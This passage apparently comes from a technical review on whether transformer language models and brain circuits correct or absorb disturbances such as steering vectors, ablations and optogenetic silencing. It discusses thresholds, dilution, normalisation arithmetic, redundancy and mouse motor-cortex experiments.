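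The correction layer reads every feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. It writes each reading, with a plus or minus sign, to a small random set of neurons. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which gives the right value if the total is off by less than 1/3. The many small readings of inactive features mostly cancel, and the rounding removes what is left. A reading of 0.9 from an active feature becomes 1. If the layer suppressed that reading too, the next AND would have no input.

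An example shows how selective such a threshold can be. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and 20 of them are active at strength 1. The activation then has a length of about √20 ≈ 4.5. Interference from the active features shifts an inactive feature's reading by about √(20/1,000) ≈ 0.14. Suppose also that the next layer sets a feature's strength to 1 if its reading is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

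A push of size 2 in a random direction is almost half as long as the activation, but it adds only about 2/√1,000 = 0.06 to each reading. Interference and the push together come to about 0.15, so the threshold removes both. A push of the same size along one inactive feature raises that feature's reading from about 0 to about 2, and the next layer treats that feature as present. The table leaves out the interference of 0.14 to keep the numbers simple.

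| Change to the activation | Change in reading | After the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random push of size 2 | 0.06 on each feature | Removed |
| Push of 0.4 along an inactive feature | 0 to 0.4 | Removed |
| Push of 0.6 along an inactive feature | 0 to 0.6 | Present, at strength 1 |
| Push of 0.6 split evenly between two inactive features | 0 to 0.42 on each | Removed |
| Push of 2 along an inactive feature | 0 to 2 | Present, at strength 1 |
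| Removing 40% of an active feature | 1 to 0.6 | Restored to strength 1 |
| Removing all of an active feature | 1 to 0 | Absent |

The protection against random pushes is incomplete, because 0.14 is only the typical size of the interference. If the interference follows a bell curve, about 2 of the 10,000 features cross the threshold by chance without any push. A random push of size 2 raises this to about 6, and one as long as the activation raises it to about 60. The original message would then be lost, because there would be three times as many false features as really active ones. Even a network that corrects noise well should therefore break down quite suddenly once the noise is strong enough.

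Correction of this kind would help researchers whose steering vectors are roughly right. A vector of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the intended feature adds 1.6 to that feature's reading, which passes the threshold of 0.5. The rest of the vector has a length of 1.2. If it points in a random direction, it adds only about 0.04 to each other feature, which the threshold removes. A vector of the same length with a similarity of 0.2 adds only 0.4 to the intended feature, so it has no effect until the researcher increases its length to at least 2.5.

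### What this means for ablation

Removing an active feature's direction gets past the threshold because a truly absent feature also gives a reading of 0. The correction layer then has nothing from which to restore the feature. The feature can come back only if a later component computes it again, either from earlier tokens or from other features that usually accompany it. In this report's terms, the model would then have compensated for the ablation rather than absorbed it.

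Correction can, however, undo the ablation of a single neuron. In Hänni and colleagues' correction layer, each feature occupies about √(d/k) neurons, where d is the number of dimensions and k the number of active features. With d = 1,000 and k = 20, each feature occupies about seven neurons, though this figure is only illustrative because their results hold for very large networks. If a researcher zeroes one of the seven, the feature's reading falls from 1 to about 0.86, and the next correction layer restores it. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would therefore see no lasting effect from any of them, even though the feature they carry together matters.

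The effect would also depend on the type of ablation. Mean and zero ablation would have the same effect on a rarely active feature. If the feature is active on 5% of texts, mean ablation of the component that writes it leaves a reading of 0.05, which the threshold turns into 0. Resample ablation instead writes the features of another text at full strength, so they pass the threshold as the text's own features would. This is one way the "spoofing" that Li and Janson describe could arise.

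### Doubts about the theory

Hänni and colleagues' proofs cover features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. They consider it plausible that real networks also use continuous features and features that are active on most inputs. A network that represents how positive a review is can't round that value to 0 or 1 without losing information, so it would have to let small pushes along that direction through, as the ring does. Hänni and colleagues also propose a gentler filter, which sets readings below a cutoff to zero and passes larger ones on unchanged. This filter would let pushes of 0.6 and 2 through at full size.

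It is also unclear which directions are meaningful to the model. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights represents the ANDs of all pairs of its input features, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover each one. The rest of the network may never use them. A researcher can therefore find a concept in a model's activations, steer along its direction and see no effect because no later component reads that direction.

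A push along a real feature can also produce an unnatural state. In the worked example, features normally have a strength of 0 or 1, so the threshold cuts a strength of 2 back to 1. An unlikely combination of features could be just as easy to detect, for example if steering switched on "female" in a text that repeatedly used "he". Defenders of the selective view can reply that natural text is full of unlikely combinations, and that a model that corrected them away would handle such text badly. But this doesn't rule out some correction towards what the context makes likely.

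Correction may happen in the components that read the stream, rather than in the stream itself. If each component applies its own threshold to the features it reads, a random push can stay in the stream at full length and still have no effect. A layer-by-layer comparison of the disturbed and undisturbed streams, like the one Hahami and colleagues made, would then show no decay even though the components had fully corrected for the push.

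### Predictions that separate the views

The absorbing view is easiest to test if we take it to mean that each layer removes a fixed share of any deviation. The selective view's predictions depend on whether a feature is continuous or on/off.

| Experiment | All deviations shrink | Selective, continuous features | Selective, on/off features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small random push | Fades | Mostly fades | No effect on the output |
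| Small push along a feature | Fades as fast as a random one | Lasts and shifts the output slightly | No effect on the output |
| Push along a feature, gradually increased | Output changes gradually | Output changes gradually | Output jumps at the threshold, then levels off |
| Push split evenly between two equally sensitive features | Fades like a push along one | Shifts both, each by about 70% as much | Has to be about 41% longer to take effect |
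| Removing an active feature at one layer | Most of it returns | It stays away unless recomputed | It stays away unless recomputed |

A jump alone would not show that correction is selective, because Hopfield's network also jumps when a push moves it into another basin. Selectivity depends on how large a push it takes to cause a jump in different directions. In the worked example, a push of about 0.5 along a feature causes one, while a random push four times as long changes almost nothing.

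Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that six language models respond more strongly to pushes along single features than to pushes along mixtures of them. This suggests that the response follows a sharper rule, such as a threshold, rather than a quadratic formula, such as the push's squared length with some directions weighted more heavily. In a stream of 1,000 numbers, a quadratic formula has at most 1,000 independent directions to weight, too few to favour 10,000 features over everything else. If the weights differed, some mixtures of sensitive features would also have more effect than the least sensitive feature alone. They caution that activation plateaus, in which small pushes barely alter the output, could also arise if the model returns stray activations to the manifold without treating particular features specially.

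A natural change that fades would be the hardest result to explain under the selective view. If a researcher replaces the activations for "He ran home" at every token with those for "She ran home", the later layers must produce the output for "She ran home", because they receive exactly the same input as they would from that sentence. The informative cases lie between this complete replacement and a single added vector. For example, the researcher could transfer only the part of the difference that represents gender, at its natural strength. Under the selective view, most of the effect should survive. If the effect instead fades as quickly as that of a random vector of the same length, this supports the absorbing view, provided that the later layers normally use the transferred part.

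## The view that most apparent resistance is not correction

A fading effect is evidence of correction only if a network without correction would behave differently. That comparison network, or null model, is a transformer whose layers read the residual stream and add their outputs as usual, but in which no component pushes a disturbed activation back towards its undisturbed value. In such a network, steering can still fade, random perturbations can have no visible effect, and ablating an attention head can reduce performance only slightly.

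Rushing and Nanda found that part of self-repair came from normalisation, which does not exist for that purpose. They had at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but this finding led them to conclude that other cases might also be side effects.

### Dilution

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to a residual stream of length 50, at right angles to it. The steered stream then has a length of 50.99, and its cosine similarity to the unsteered stream is 50/50.99 = 0.981. Suppose also that later layers add the same outputs to both streams, always at right angles to the added vector, until the unsteered stream has a length of 250. The similarity rises to 0.999 and the angle between the streams falls from 11.3 degrees to 2.3, even though the later layers have removed none of the added vector.

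Growth on this scale is realistic. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which makes the stream nearly five times as long. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base but only 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B. With a factor of 1.5, the similarity in the example would rise only to 0.991, so a larger rise in Gemma-2-2B would need another explanation.

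The stream would grow even if every layer wrote an unrelated vector. If each vector had length 1, the sum after L layers would be about √L long, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates. The exponential growth in GPT2-XL is faster. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that old features are hard to cancel because layers receive the stream only after normalisation, which obscures how large a cancelling vector has to be. It is easier to write each new feature a little larger, which makes the old ones matter less. If that is right, a steering vector should be hard to cancel too. But the stream shrinks in some of the models they compared, so some networks may have learned to predict its length well enough to cancel old features.

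Dilution weakens an intervention. After normalisation, the push in the example makes up 20% of the length of the next layer's input, but only 4% later on. Anything the model itself added at that layer is diluted in the same way.

Researchers can tell dilution from correction by measuring the absolute size of the difference between the two streams. In the example, the difference stays at 10 without correction. If the layers had removed 80% of the push, it would be 2, but the similarity would rise only from 0.999 to 0.99997, which is hard to see on a graph. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), changes of size 5 in the stream's direction grew to 123.8 by the last layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that small disturbances grew in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last few. Dilution can't explain the shrinkage, because it leaves the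 absolute difference unchanged.

### Pushes that nothing reads

As in the earlier threshold example, a random push barely affects a component that reads one direction. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a push of length 10 typically changes the reading by only 0.16. Removing a random direction also has little effect, since a stream of length 50 has only about 0.8 units along that direction. In the control tests in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction at every layer changed the number of answers showing the studied behaviour from 21 to 19 out of 50 in one test and left it at 23 in another. Removing the direction fitted to the behaviour reduced the counts to 9 and 5.

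*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) made the same comparison with added vectors. In 72 cases where a changed prompt had made a model fail, moving the activation halfway back to its value on the original prompt raised the right answer's margin by 2.153 on average. Random pushes of the same size raised it by 0.013. These averages exaggerate the contrast because random pushes help about as often as they hurt, so their effects cancel out. A fairer measure is the share of failures that turned into right answers, which was 51.4% for the halfway move and 2.8% for random pushes.

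Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, attribute such results to the null space, the set of directions along which a small push leaves every logit unchanged. When they added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector, the steered text hardly changed. But the random vectors had a length of 1, so this is weak evidence if the steering vectors were much longer.

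Strong random pushes do have effects. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), between 40% and 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, had a consistent effect when added at the strength of real features, though most of the effects were hard to classify. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* described GPT-2-XL as "somewhat resistant" to random vectors because they did not seem to change what its text was about. Yet a random vector as long as a strong anger vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. A network that erased random pushes would not show these effects. Normalisation may partly explain them. A random push as long as the stream makes the model divide everything by 1.41 times as much, which reduces every natural signal to 71% of its usual size.

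A push stays in the residual stream at full size whether components read little of it or filter it out with a threshold. Testing pushes of different sizes helps to separate these cases. If components read little of the push, doubling it should double its small effect, without the jump that a threshold produces. In *Chaos in reason*, the disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, as the null model predicts.

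The best evidence here against the null model is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that single features have more effect than mixtures. They measured the difference with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures have no disadvantage. Random directions, directions of greatest variance and differences between unrelated activations all gave average values between 2.03 and 2.05, while directions built from contrasting prompts gave 2.42. With an exponent of 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 6% longer than a push along one of them to have the same effect. If the directions had fully independent thresholds, the mixture would have to be 41% longer.

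The departure from the null model is therefore real but small. The true departure may be larger than the measured one, because the researchers' directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the directions had a similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. Even so, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that activation plateaus might reflect a learned robustness other than error correction.

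### The arithmetic of normalisation

Let r be the final stream, u the direction that raises the right token's score, and S the factor by which the model divides the stream. The score is

logit = (r·u)/S.

Ablating a head in the last layer changes r by some vector Δ, and the factor becomes S′. The new score is (r·u + Δ·u)/S′. The first part equals (S/S′) times the old score. In the second, Δ·u/S is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, measured with the old factor. Subtracting the old score gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

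Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

S/S′ is usually above 1, because the head's output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream. If the ratio is 1.02, the score is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so 0.29 appears to have been repaired, even though no other component has changed its output.

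Much of that repair doesn't change the text the model produces. Probabilities depend on the gaps between tokens' scores, and normalisation raises a competing token's score too. At a ratio of 1.02, a lead of 10 over another token grows by 0.2, but a lead of 1 grows by only 0.02. Measuring the right token's score alone will therefore show more repair than measuring its lead over a close competitor.

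Steering usually has the opposite effect on the factor. If the push of 10 on a stream of 50 reaches the output undiluted, the ratio is 0.981, and an existing score of 15 falls by about 0.3 regardless of what the vector represents.

Researchers can check for this by freezing normalisation, which means reusing the normalisation factors from the undisturbed run in the disturbed one. Any repair that remains must come from other components. Rushing and Nanda suggest that 30% of the repair disappears, while Ahmad and colleagues found that at most 4.5% did in the cases they checked.

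A model without normalisation would be a stricter control. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from the GPT-2 family by replacing each variable scaling factor with a constant, one at a time, while training continued. The models predicted text only slightly worse than the originals. In the original GPT-2 small, calculating a head's direct effect with a fixed factor instead of a recalculated one gave an average error of 49% of the effect's size. The error was zero in the version without normalisation because its factors are constant, and for the same reason any self-repair in that version could not come from rescaling. However, the extra training also changed the models in other ways and made them overconfident.

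Normalisation also limits how much later layers can counteract a strong push. Each later layer reads a stream rescaled to a standard size, however large the push was. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses this to prove that the layers' combined reaction has an upper limit. If the limit were 40, later layers could cancel a push of 10 completely, but at least 60 of a push of 100 would remain. The limit applies to deliberate correction as well.

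### Fixed opposition

Some components routinely subtract part of what an earlier component wrote. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a token's score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, but the later component is following the same rule as before.

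A counterweight also reduces the effect of steering. If a researcher doubles the first component's output, the counterweight subtracts twice as much, and only 30% of the added signal gets through. The same proportion gets through when the signal varies naturally from one text to another.

A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that compensates when something is missing, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the signal gradually. The table compares three hypothetical later components as a researcher reduces an earlier component's output from its normal value of 1. In a full ablation, each changes its own output by 0.7.

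| Output left in the earlier component | Counterweight writes | Backup that starts below half writes | Corrector that supplies 70% of the shortfall writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.525 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | −0.175 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The backup's response is flat and then rises, which distinguishes it from the other two. The counterweight's and the corrector's responses are both linear, so the doses alone don't separate them. They differ in the undisturbed model, where the counterweight is already subtracting and the corrector adds nothing. But if the counterweight also adds a constant 0.7 for some unrelated reason, the two columns would be identical. A researcher would then have to compare them on ordinary texts where the earlier component writes less. The counterweight's output would still follow the signal,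 whereas the corrector would add nothing because there would be no shortfall to make up.

### Two copies

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock mattered.

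Suppose two attention heads each write 1 in the same direction, and a later neuron adds their outputs but can't go above 1. Ablating either head leaves the neuron at 1, and ablating both reduces it to 0. When only one is ablated, the other writes exactly what it wrote before. If it had been silent and started writing only after the ablation, it would be a backup.

Ablating components together reveals that their functions overlap. In the GPT-2 name task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads and eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to only 0.67. Joint ablation doesn't show whether any head changed its output when the others were removed. To test that, researchers have to compare each head's output before and after the removal.

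Pure redundancy requires an output with a ceiling, like the neuron's. If the neuron added its inputs, losing one head would halve its output and the researcher would notice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this strict simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that effects are usually additive.

### Does the label matter?

These mechanisms can combine. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 1 on a score of 15, with a counterweight that subtracts 0.4 of it and a normalisation ratio of 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 0.612 − 0.3 ≈ 0.31 rather than 1, so the model appears to repair 69% of the damage even though no error correction occurs.

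People who worry about resistance can accept all of this and still worry, because a researcher can wrongly dismiss an important head whether a counterweight or a backup masks the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda doubt that models repair themselves on purpose, but still call ablation "an unreliable tool" because of self-repair. They add that the problem is limited when researchers only need to know which components matter, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Components near the cutoff can still be misclassified.

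The cause of the resistance affects how researchers can overcome it. They can offset dilution by injecting the steering vector later or scaling it to the residual stream, and they can find redundant heads by ablating several at once. If a component cancels a fixed 70% of the vector's effect, they can measure that share once and make the vector about three times as strong, at least where the response is linear. A component that pulled activations towards whatever the context made likely would be harder to deal with, because its resistance would vary with the text, so a strength that worked on one prompt might fail on another.

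## Do brain circuits undo disturbances?

Neuroscientists can test whether a brain circuit corrects errors by changing the activity of chosen neurons and recording what happens next. They mostly use optogenetics, which means making neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switching them on or off with a laser. In some experiments, activity returned to where it would have been without the disturbance. But the best-documented recovery needed an undisturbed copy of the same information elsewhere in the brain. Other disturbances lasted or moved the circuit into another of its normal states.

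### Silencing one side of the motor cortex

The clearest case of recovery comes from mice that have to remember a decision. *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a mouse feels with its whiskers whether a pole is further forward or further back, waits 1.7 seconds, and then licks to the left or right for water. During the wait, many neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area near the front of each hemisphere, fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. This difference is called selectivity.

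*Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (Janelia Research Campus, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers at the institute used a laser to briefly switch off these motor-planning neurons on one side. Activity fell to zero, but once the laser was off, it quickly returned to the level it would have reached by then, and the mice completed the task normally. Shaul Druckmann, a theorist on the study, pointed out that existing models didn't reproduce this recovery. In the models, activity resumed from where it had stopped and stayed slightly behind. Since activity in the mice caught up, the circuit must have got the missing information from somewhere.

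The source was the other hemisphere. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres at once, selectivity did not recover and the mice did poorly. When they cut the connection between the hemispheres and silenced one, that hemisphere did not recover either, although the other was still working.

Karel Svoboda, who led the experiments, called the recovery "almost eerily perfect". Later measurements showed a less complete recovery. In 79 sessions with 27 mice, Chen and colleagues found that after silencing one side, selectivity at the end of the wait averaged 2.24 spikes per second, 78% of the 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time instead of 83.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

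These averages combine mice that responded very differently. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silenced, and these mice recovered best. In others, silencing the left ALM also abolished selectivity in the right ALM, and neither side recovered afterwards. Silencing the right ALM in these mice had little effect on the left. Many mice fell in between. The dominant side depended on the task. The mice normally felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant.

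Having the information in both hemispheres therefore did not guarantee that one could back up the other. In undisturbed trials, the two hemispheres nearly always signalled the same choice, and a researcher could predict the mouse's lick from either. Yet they agreed less closely in the sessions where each could function without the other. Close agreement was partly a sign that one side was driving the other, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a good backup if someone looked only at undisturbed activity.

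### How the intact side restores the silenced one

If each hemisphere depends heavily on the other, silence on one side spreads. If they barely influence each other, the intact side can't restore the silenced one. Chen and colleagues looked for a way around this by fitting a simple model to undisturbed trials. Let x be the strength with which one hemisphere signals the choice, and y the same for the other. At the next moment,

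new x = αx + βy.

Here α is the share of its own signal that the hemisphere keeps, and β is the influence of the other hemisphere. The model allowed β to differ between strong and weak x, but didn't require it to. The two values differed in nearly all sessions, and the other hemisphere had more influence when x was weak.

The example below uses invented numbers to show why this helps. Both hemispheres start at 1. A laser holds one at 0 for four steps and then releases it. Without the laser, both would stay at 1 in every row.

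| Influence of the other side | Intact side after four steps of silencing | Silenced side four steps after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always strong (α = 0.7, β = 0.3) | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Always weak (α = 0.95, β = 0.05) | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Strong only when x is below 0.5 (α = 0.95, β = 0.3 or 0.05) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Chen and colleagues then tested the idea directly by silencing one side late in the wait. The other side lost more of its signal on trials where that signal had been weak beforehand, though the statistical support was modest (p < 0.05, one-sided). In undisturbed trials, mice also chose more accurately when the influence between the sides depended more on signal strength, so the same mechanism may protect the memory from the brain's own noise.

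A rule like this protects strong signals, whether or not they are correct. Suppose an experimenter pushes one hemisphere to −1, a strong signal for the opposite choice, instead of silencing it. Both sides now have strong signals, so they influence each other only weakly. Four steps later, the pushed side is still at −0.66, whereas the silenced side in the table had recovered to 0.67. By this logic, a circuit that recovers well from ablation could still be easy to steer.

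It is still unclear how the brain acquires this robustness, according to Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025), who followed the same ALM neurons while mice learned the task. Chen and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks on the same task. These became robust to silencing without ever experiencing it in training, but only if the network consisted of two weakly connected modules, training changed only the connections within each module, and the units were nonlinear. Some networks that didn't meet these conditions still developed attractors, but they were not robust in the way the mice were. That counts against the simplest form of the absorbing view, in which having attractors is enough for robustness.

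### Returning to the wrong state

Other recordings from ALM suggest that the memory has two attractors, one for each direction. During the wait, activity moved towards one of two end points. A brief optogenetic disturbance usually didn't change which one it reached. When it occasionally did, the mouse licked in the wrong direction.

Briefly silencing both hemispheres produced a more extreme version of this. Averaged over trials, selectivity disappeared, and the mice licked in random directions. On single trials, however, activity in ALM still predicted which way the mouse would lick. The circuit had apparently settled back into one of its two usual states, but the memory of which one was correct had been lost. A researcher who measured only how normal the activity looked would have counted this as successful correction.

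Stimulation can also have longer-lasting effects than silencing. When researchers briefly activated the neurons in one hemisphere that carry ALM's output to lower parts of the brain, population activity stayed altered and later movements shifted towards the opposite side. ALM also maintains its states only with continuous excitation from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that in turn needs excitation from ALM. So it is still debatable whether the attractors belong to ALM or to a larger loop.

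Fruit flies have a circuit that can settle into many states rather than two. It is a heading ring like the one in models of mammals, but the fly's structure is physically ring-shaped. It carries a single hill of activity, which fly researchers call a bump. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes how the bump follows the fly's turns, even in darkness, and stays in place when the fly stops. According to Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, the bump locks onto one of two competing external cues and occasionally switches to the other. If a cue moves, the bump slides or jumps after it.

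When two cues compete, the fly's ring therefore follows one, and the other has almost no effect until the bump switches. If the ring averaged out the competing signal as noise, two cues on opposite sides might produce a heading that matched neither. If someone tried to steer such a circuit, a push that was slightly too weak would seem to do nothing, and a slightly stronger one would take over completely.

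### Stimulating five neurons at a time

Researchers had previously pushed the state of a continuous attractor along its line or ring only in flies. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this in mice. The researchers studied a group of neurons in the hypothalamus whose activity rises with the intensity of aggression and stays high for some time. Mice can't fight during the experiment because the equipment for stimulating single cells requires their heads to be fixed. Many of the same neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight, so the researchers had the mice watch fights instead.

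The researchers fitted a model to recordings from nine mice and found two main dimensions of activity. Activity built up and faded slowly along one dimension and changed quickly along the other. They then took the fighting mice away and stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to one dimension, for two seconds every 20 seconds.

When the researchers stimulated the "slow" neurons, activity moved along the line and had not returned to its starting point by the next pulse, so the effects added up. The slow dimension had a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. If the decay were a simple exponential, 67% to 90% of a pulse's effect would remain after 20 seconds. The build-up levelled off after the third pulse, so the line probably covers only a limited range. When they stimulated the "fast" neurons, activity left the line and was back near its earlier position before the next pulse.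 When they moved activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position on the line rather than its original one.

This is very close to what the selective view predicts. The circuit kept the accumulated effect of one kind of push while removing the effect of the other. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

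However, activity may return to the line without any error correction. A neuron's activity fades without input, and in Kleinfeld's two-neuron circuit, a pattern with an eigenvalue of zero disappears because the network doesn't sustain it. The persistence of activity along the line in the hypothalamus does need explaining. At rest, the slow and fast neurons' own activity decayed at similar rates, so the difference probably comes from their connections. Stimulating a single slow neuron raised the activity of other slow neurons but had little effect on the fast ones. Across eight mice, activity also lasted longer in those with stronger connections between slow neurons (r² = 0.87).

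In a residual stream, by contrast, signals persist by default. If a push fades, that is therefore stronger evidence of active correction in a language model than in a brain, provided the researcher has ruled out dilution.

The mechanism in the hypothalamus is also open to dispute. Most models of continuous attractors use fast synapses and need precisely tuned connections, but Vinograd and colleagues' simulations matched the observed persistence only with chemical signals that last around 20 seconds. They also describe the line attractor as approximate. Stimulating either group of neurons did not visibly change the mice's behavior, so the experiment doesn't establish whether pushing the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

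### Stimulation that doesn't reach behaviour

O'Shea and co-workers used light and electric current to disturb monkeys' motor cortex during reaching movements. They wanted to know whether the circuit can produce almost any combination of activity patterns or only the few that a task needs, and they concluded that its dynamics make the computation robust.

Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, sent single pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes into the motor cortex of three macaques. Neurons across the recorded area fired within 12 milliseconds and were then usually inhibited for up to 150 milliseconds. Stronger pulses lengthened the inhibition. When inhibition pushes firing below its normal level, it is a second disturbance, even though it resembles a circuit cancelling excess activity. It could also erase some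 of the activity that was there before the pulse.

Stimulation can also fail to change behaviour simply because it is too weak, and not because the circuit corrects for it. Small electric currents in a monkey's motor cortex easily produce movements, but early attempts to do the same with light changed cortical activity without visibly moving the body. *Forelimb movements evoked by optogenetic stimulation of the macaque motor cortex* suggests that the neurons had too little of the light-sensitive protein, or that the light didn't get far enough into the tissue. With better viral vectors to deliver the protein, light did move the monkeys' forelimbs.

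The effect of stimulation depends on which neurons are stimulated as well as how strongly. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* used artificial networks, fitted to recordings of brain activity, to calculate how much each neuron would affect movement. This identified a few neurons whose stimulation had the strongest effect in a simulated mouse, but the method has not yet been shown to work in a real mouse.

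### Why sudden silencing can mislead

Recovery can make an area seem less important than it is, but silencing an area can also exaggerate its importance. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* reviews cases in which suddenly inactivating a motor or sensory area of the forebrain caused severe problems, while animals that had permanently lost the same area were unaffected or recovered within days. In songbirds, suddenly inactivating one region caused problems indirectly, through its effect on a second area downstream. The birds' behaviour recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity. The downstream area had apparently needed the first region to keep its activity in a normal range, not to supply the instructions for the behaviour.

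This closely resembles the "spoofing" that Li and Janson describe in ablated language models, where much of the damage comes from giving later layers an input unlike those they normally receive.

Permanently removing a brain area is not a reliable guide to what it does either. Two areas of a monkey's brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that monkeys who permanently lost either one had only temporary difficulties, but those who lost both had lasting ones. If a behaviour survives a lesion, the area may never have been needed, or another area may have taken over.

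Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by waiting for the animal to recover and then silencing the suspected substitute. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* did this with four mice. On the first day, silencing a frontal area on one side for one second prevented the mice from moving their eyes towards the opposite side during that second, raising their average reaction time from 0.89 to 1.69 seconds. After about four days of repeated silencing, they could make the movement again, and their reaction times with silencing (0.83 seconds) and without it (0.59) no longer differed significantly. The other hemisphere had learned to compensate, so when the researchers also silenced the same area there, the problem returned, with a reaction time of 1.27 seconds compared with 0.45.

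There are further side effects of the method itself:

- **Spread.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, note that the effects of silencing a small region extend beyond the neurons that the light targets. In the visual cortex of monkeys, *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* found that nearby neurons could become less active, more active, or a mixture of both.
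- **Incomplete silencing.** If some of the area remains active, it may be enough to support the behaviour, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out, and researchers may then underestimate the area's role.
- **Rebound.** In mice trained to reach for food pellets, suddenly inhibiting the cortex stopped the movement. When the inhibition ended, hungry mice made a complete and normal-looking reach, even with no pellet there.

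Silencing cells can also move a circuit into a different stable arrangement. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Researchers marked the 6% of cells in one area that had been active when mice were in a place they associated with cocaine. Silencing those cells activated a different, previously quiet set, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The network's strong response to the disturbance replaced its old map of the place instead of restoring it.

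### Where the comparison with a transformer breaks down

A transformer has no second hemisphere, but the unsteered activations of earlier tokens may be the nearest equivalent. Steering every token would then be like silencing both hemispheres, so if correction in a language model works as it does in ALM, it should be much weaker when the steering covers the whole text. But the two hemispheres hold nearly the same information about the choice, whereas each token's activations represent a different point in the text, so earlier tokens hold no copy of a conclusion that the model first reaches at the latest token.

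The disturbances also differ in duration. In mice, ALM recovered after neuroscientists switched off the laser. Researchers usually leave a steering vector or an ablation in place for the whole answer, so an ablated head can't resume its normal output, and only other components can make up for it. Changing only a single token or layer is closer to the mouse experiments.

Brains and language models also face different kinds of noise. Neurons fire somewhat randomly, so an animal benefits from constantly correcting errors. A transformer produces essentially the same activations each time it receives the same text. It must still handle interference between features, but that interference depends on the text and may be very different from a random perturbation or a steering vector.

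Ablation in a language model avoids some of the problems with lasers. It changes exactly the numbers the researcher selects, and the same text can be run with and without it. The songbird problem remains and may be worse, because a model's weights are fixed while it answers, so later layers can't gradually adjust to a missing input. Ordinary ablation is therefore like sudden silencing, and only ablation followed by further training resembles a permanent lesion with time to recover. Baroni and colleagues did the second kind when they gradually removed normalisation from GPT-2 while continuing to train it.

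## Do disturbances fade as they pass through a transformer's layers?

Theory does not predict whether a disturbance to a transformer's activations will grow or fade in later layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on how much of a disturbance remains by multiplying factors for the later layers, some of which shrink it while others enlarge it. None of these factors is guaranteed to stay below 1, so only experiments on trained models can show whether disturbances fade.

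Some experiments test for an activation plateau, a range of disturbances over which the output barely changes. Others measure the disturbance as it passes through the residual stream, where it may persist without affecting the output.

### Plateaus in early experiments

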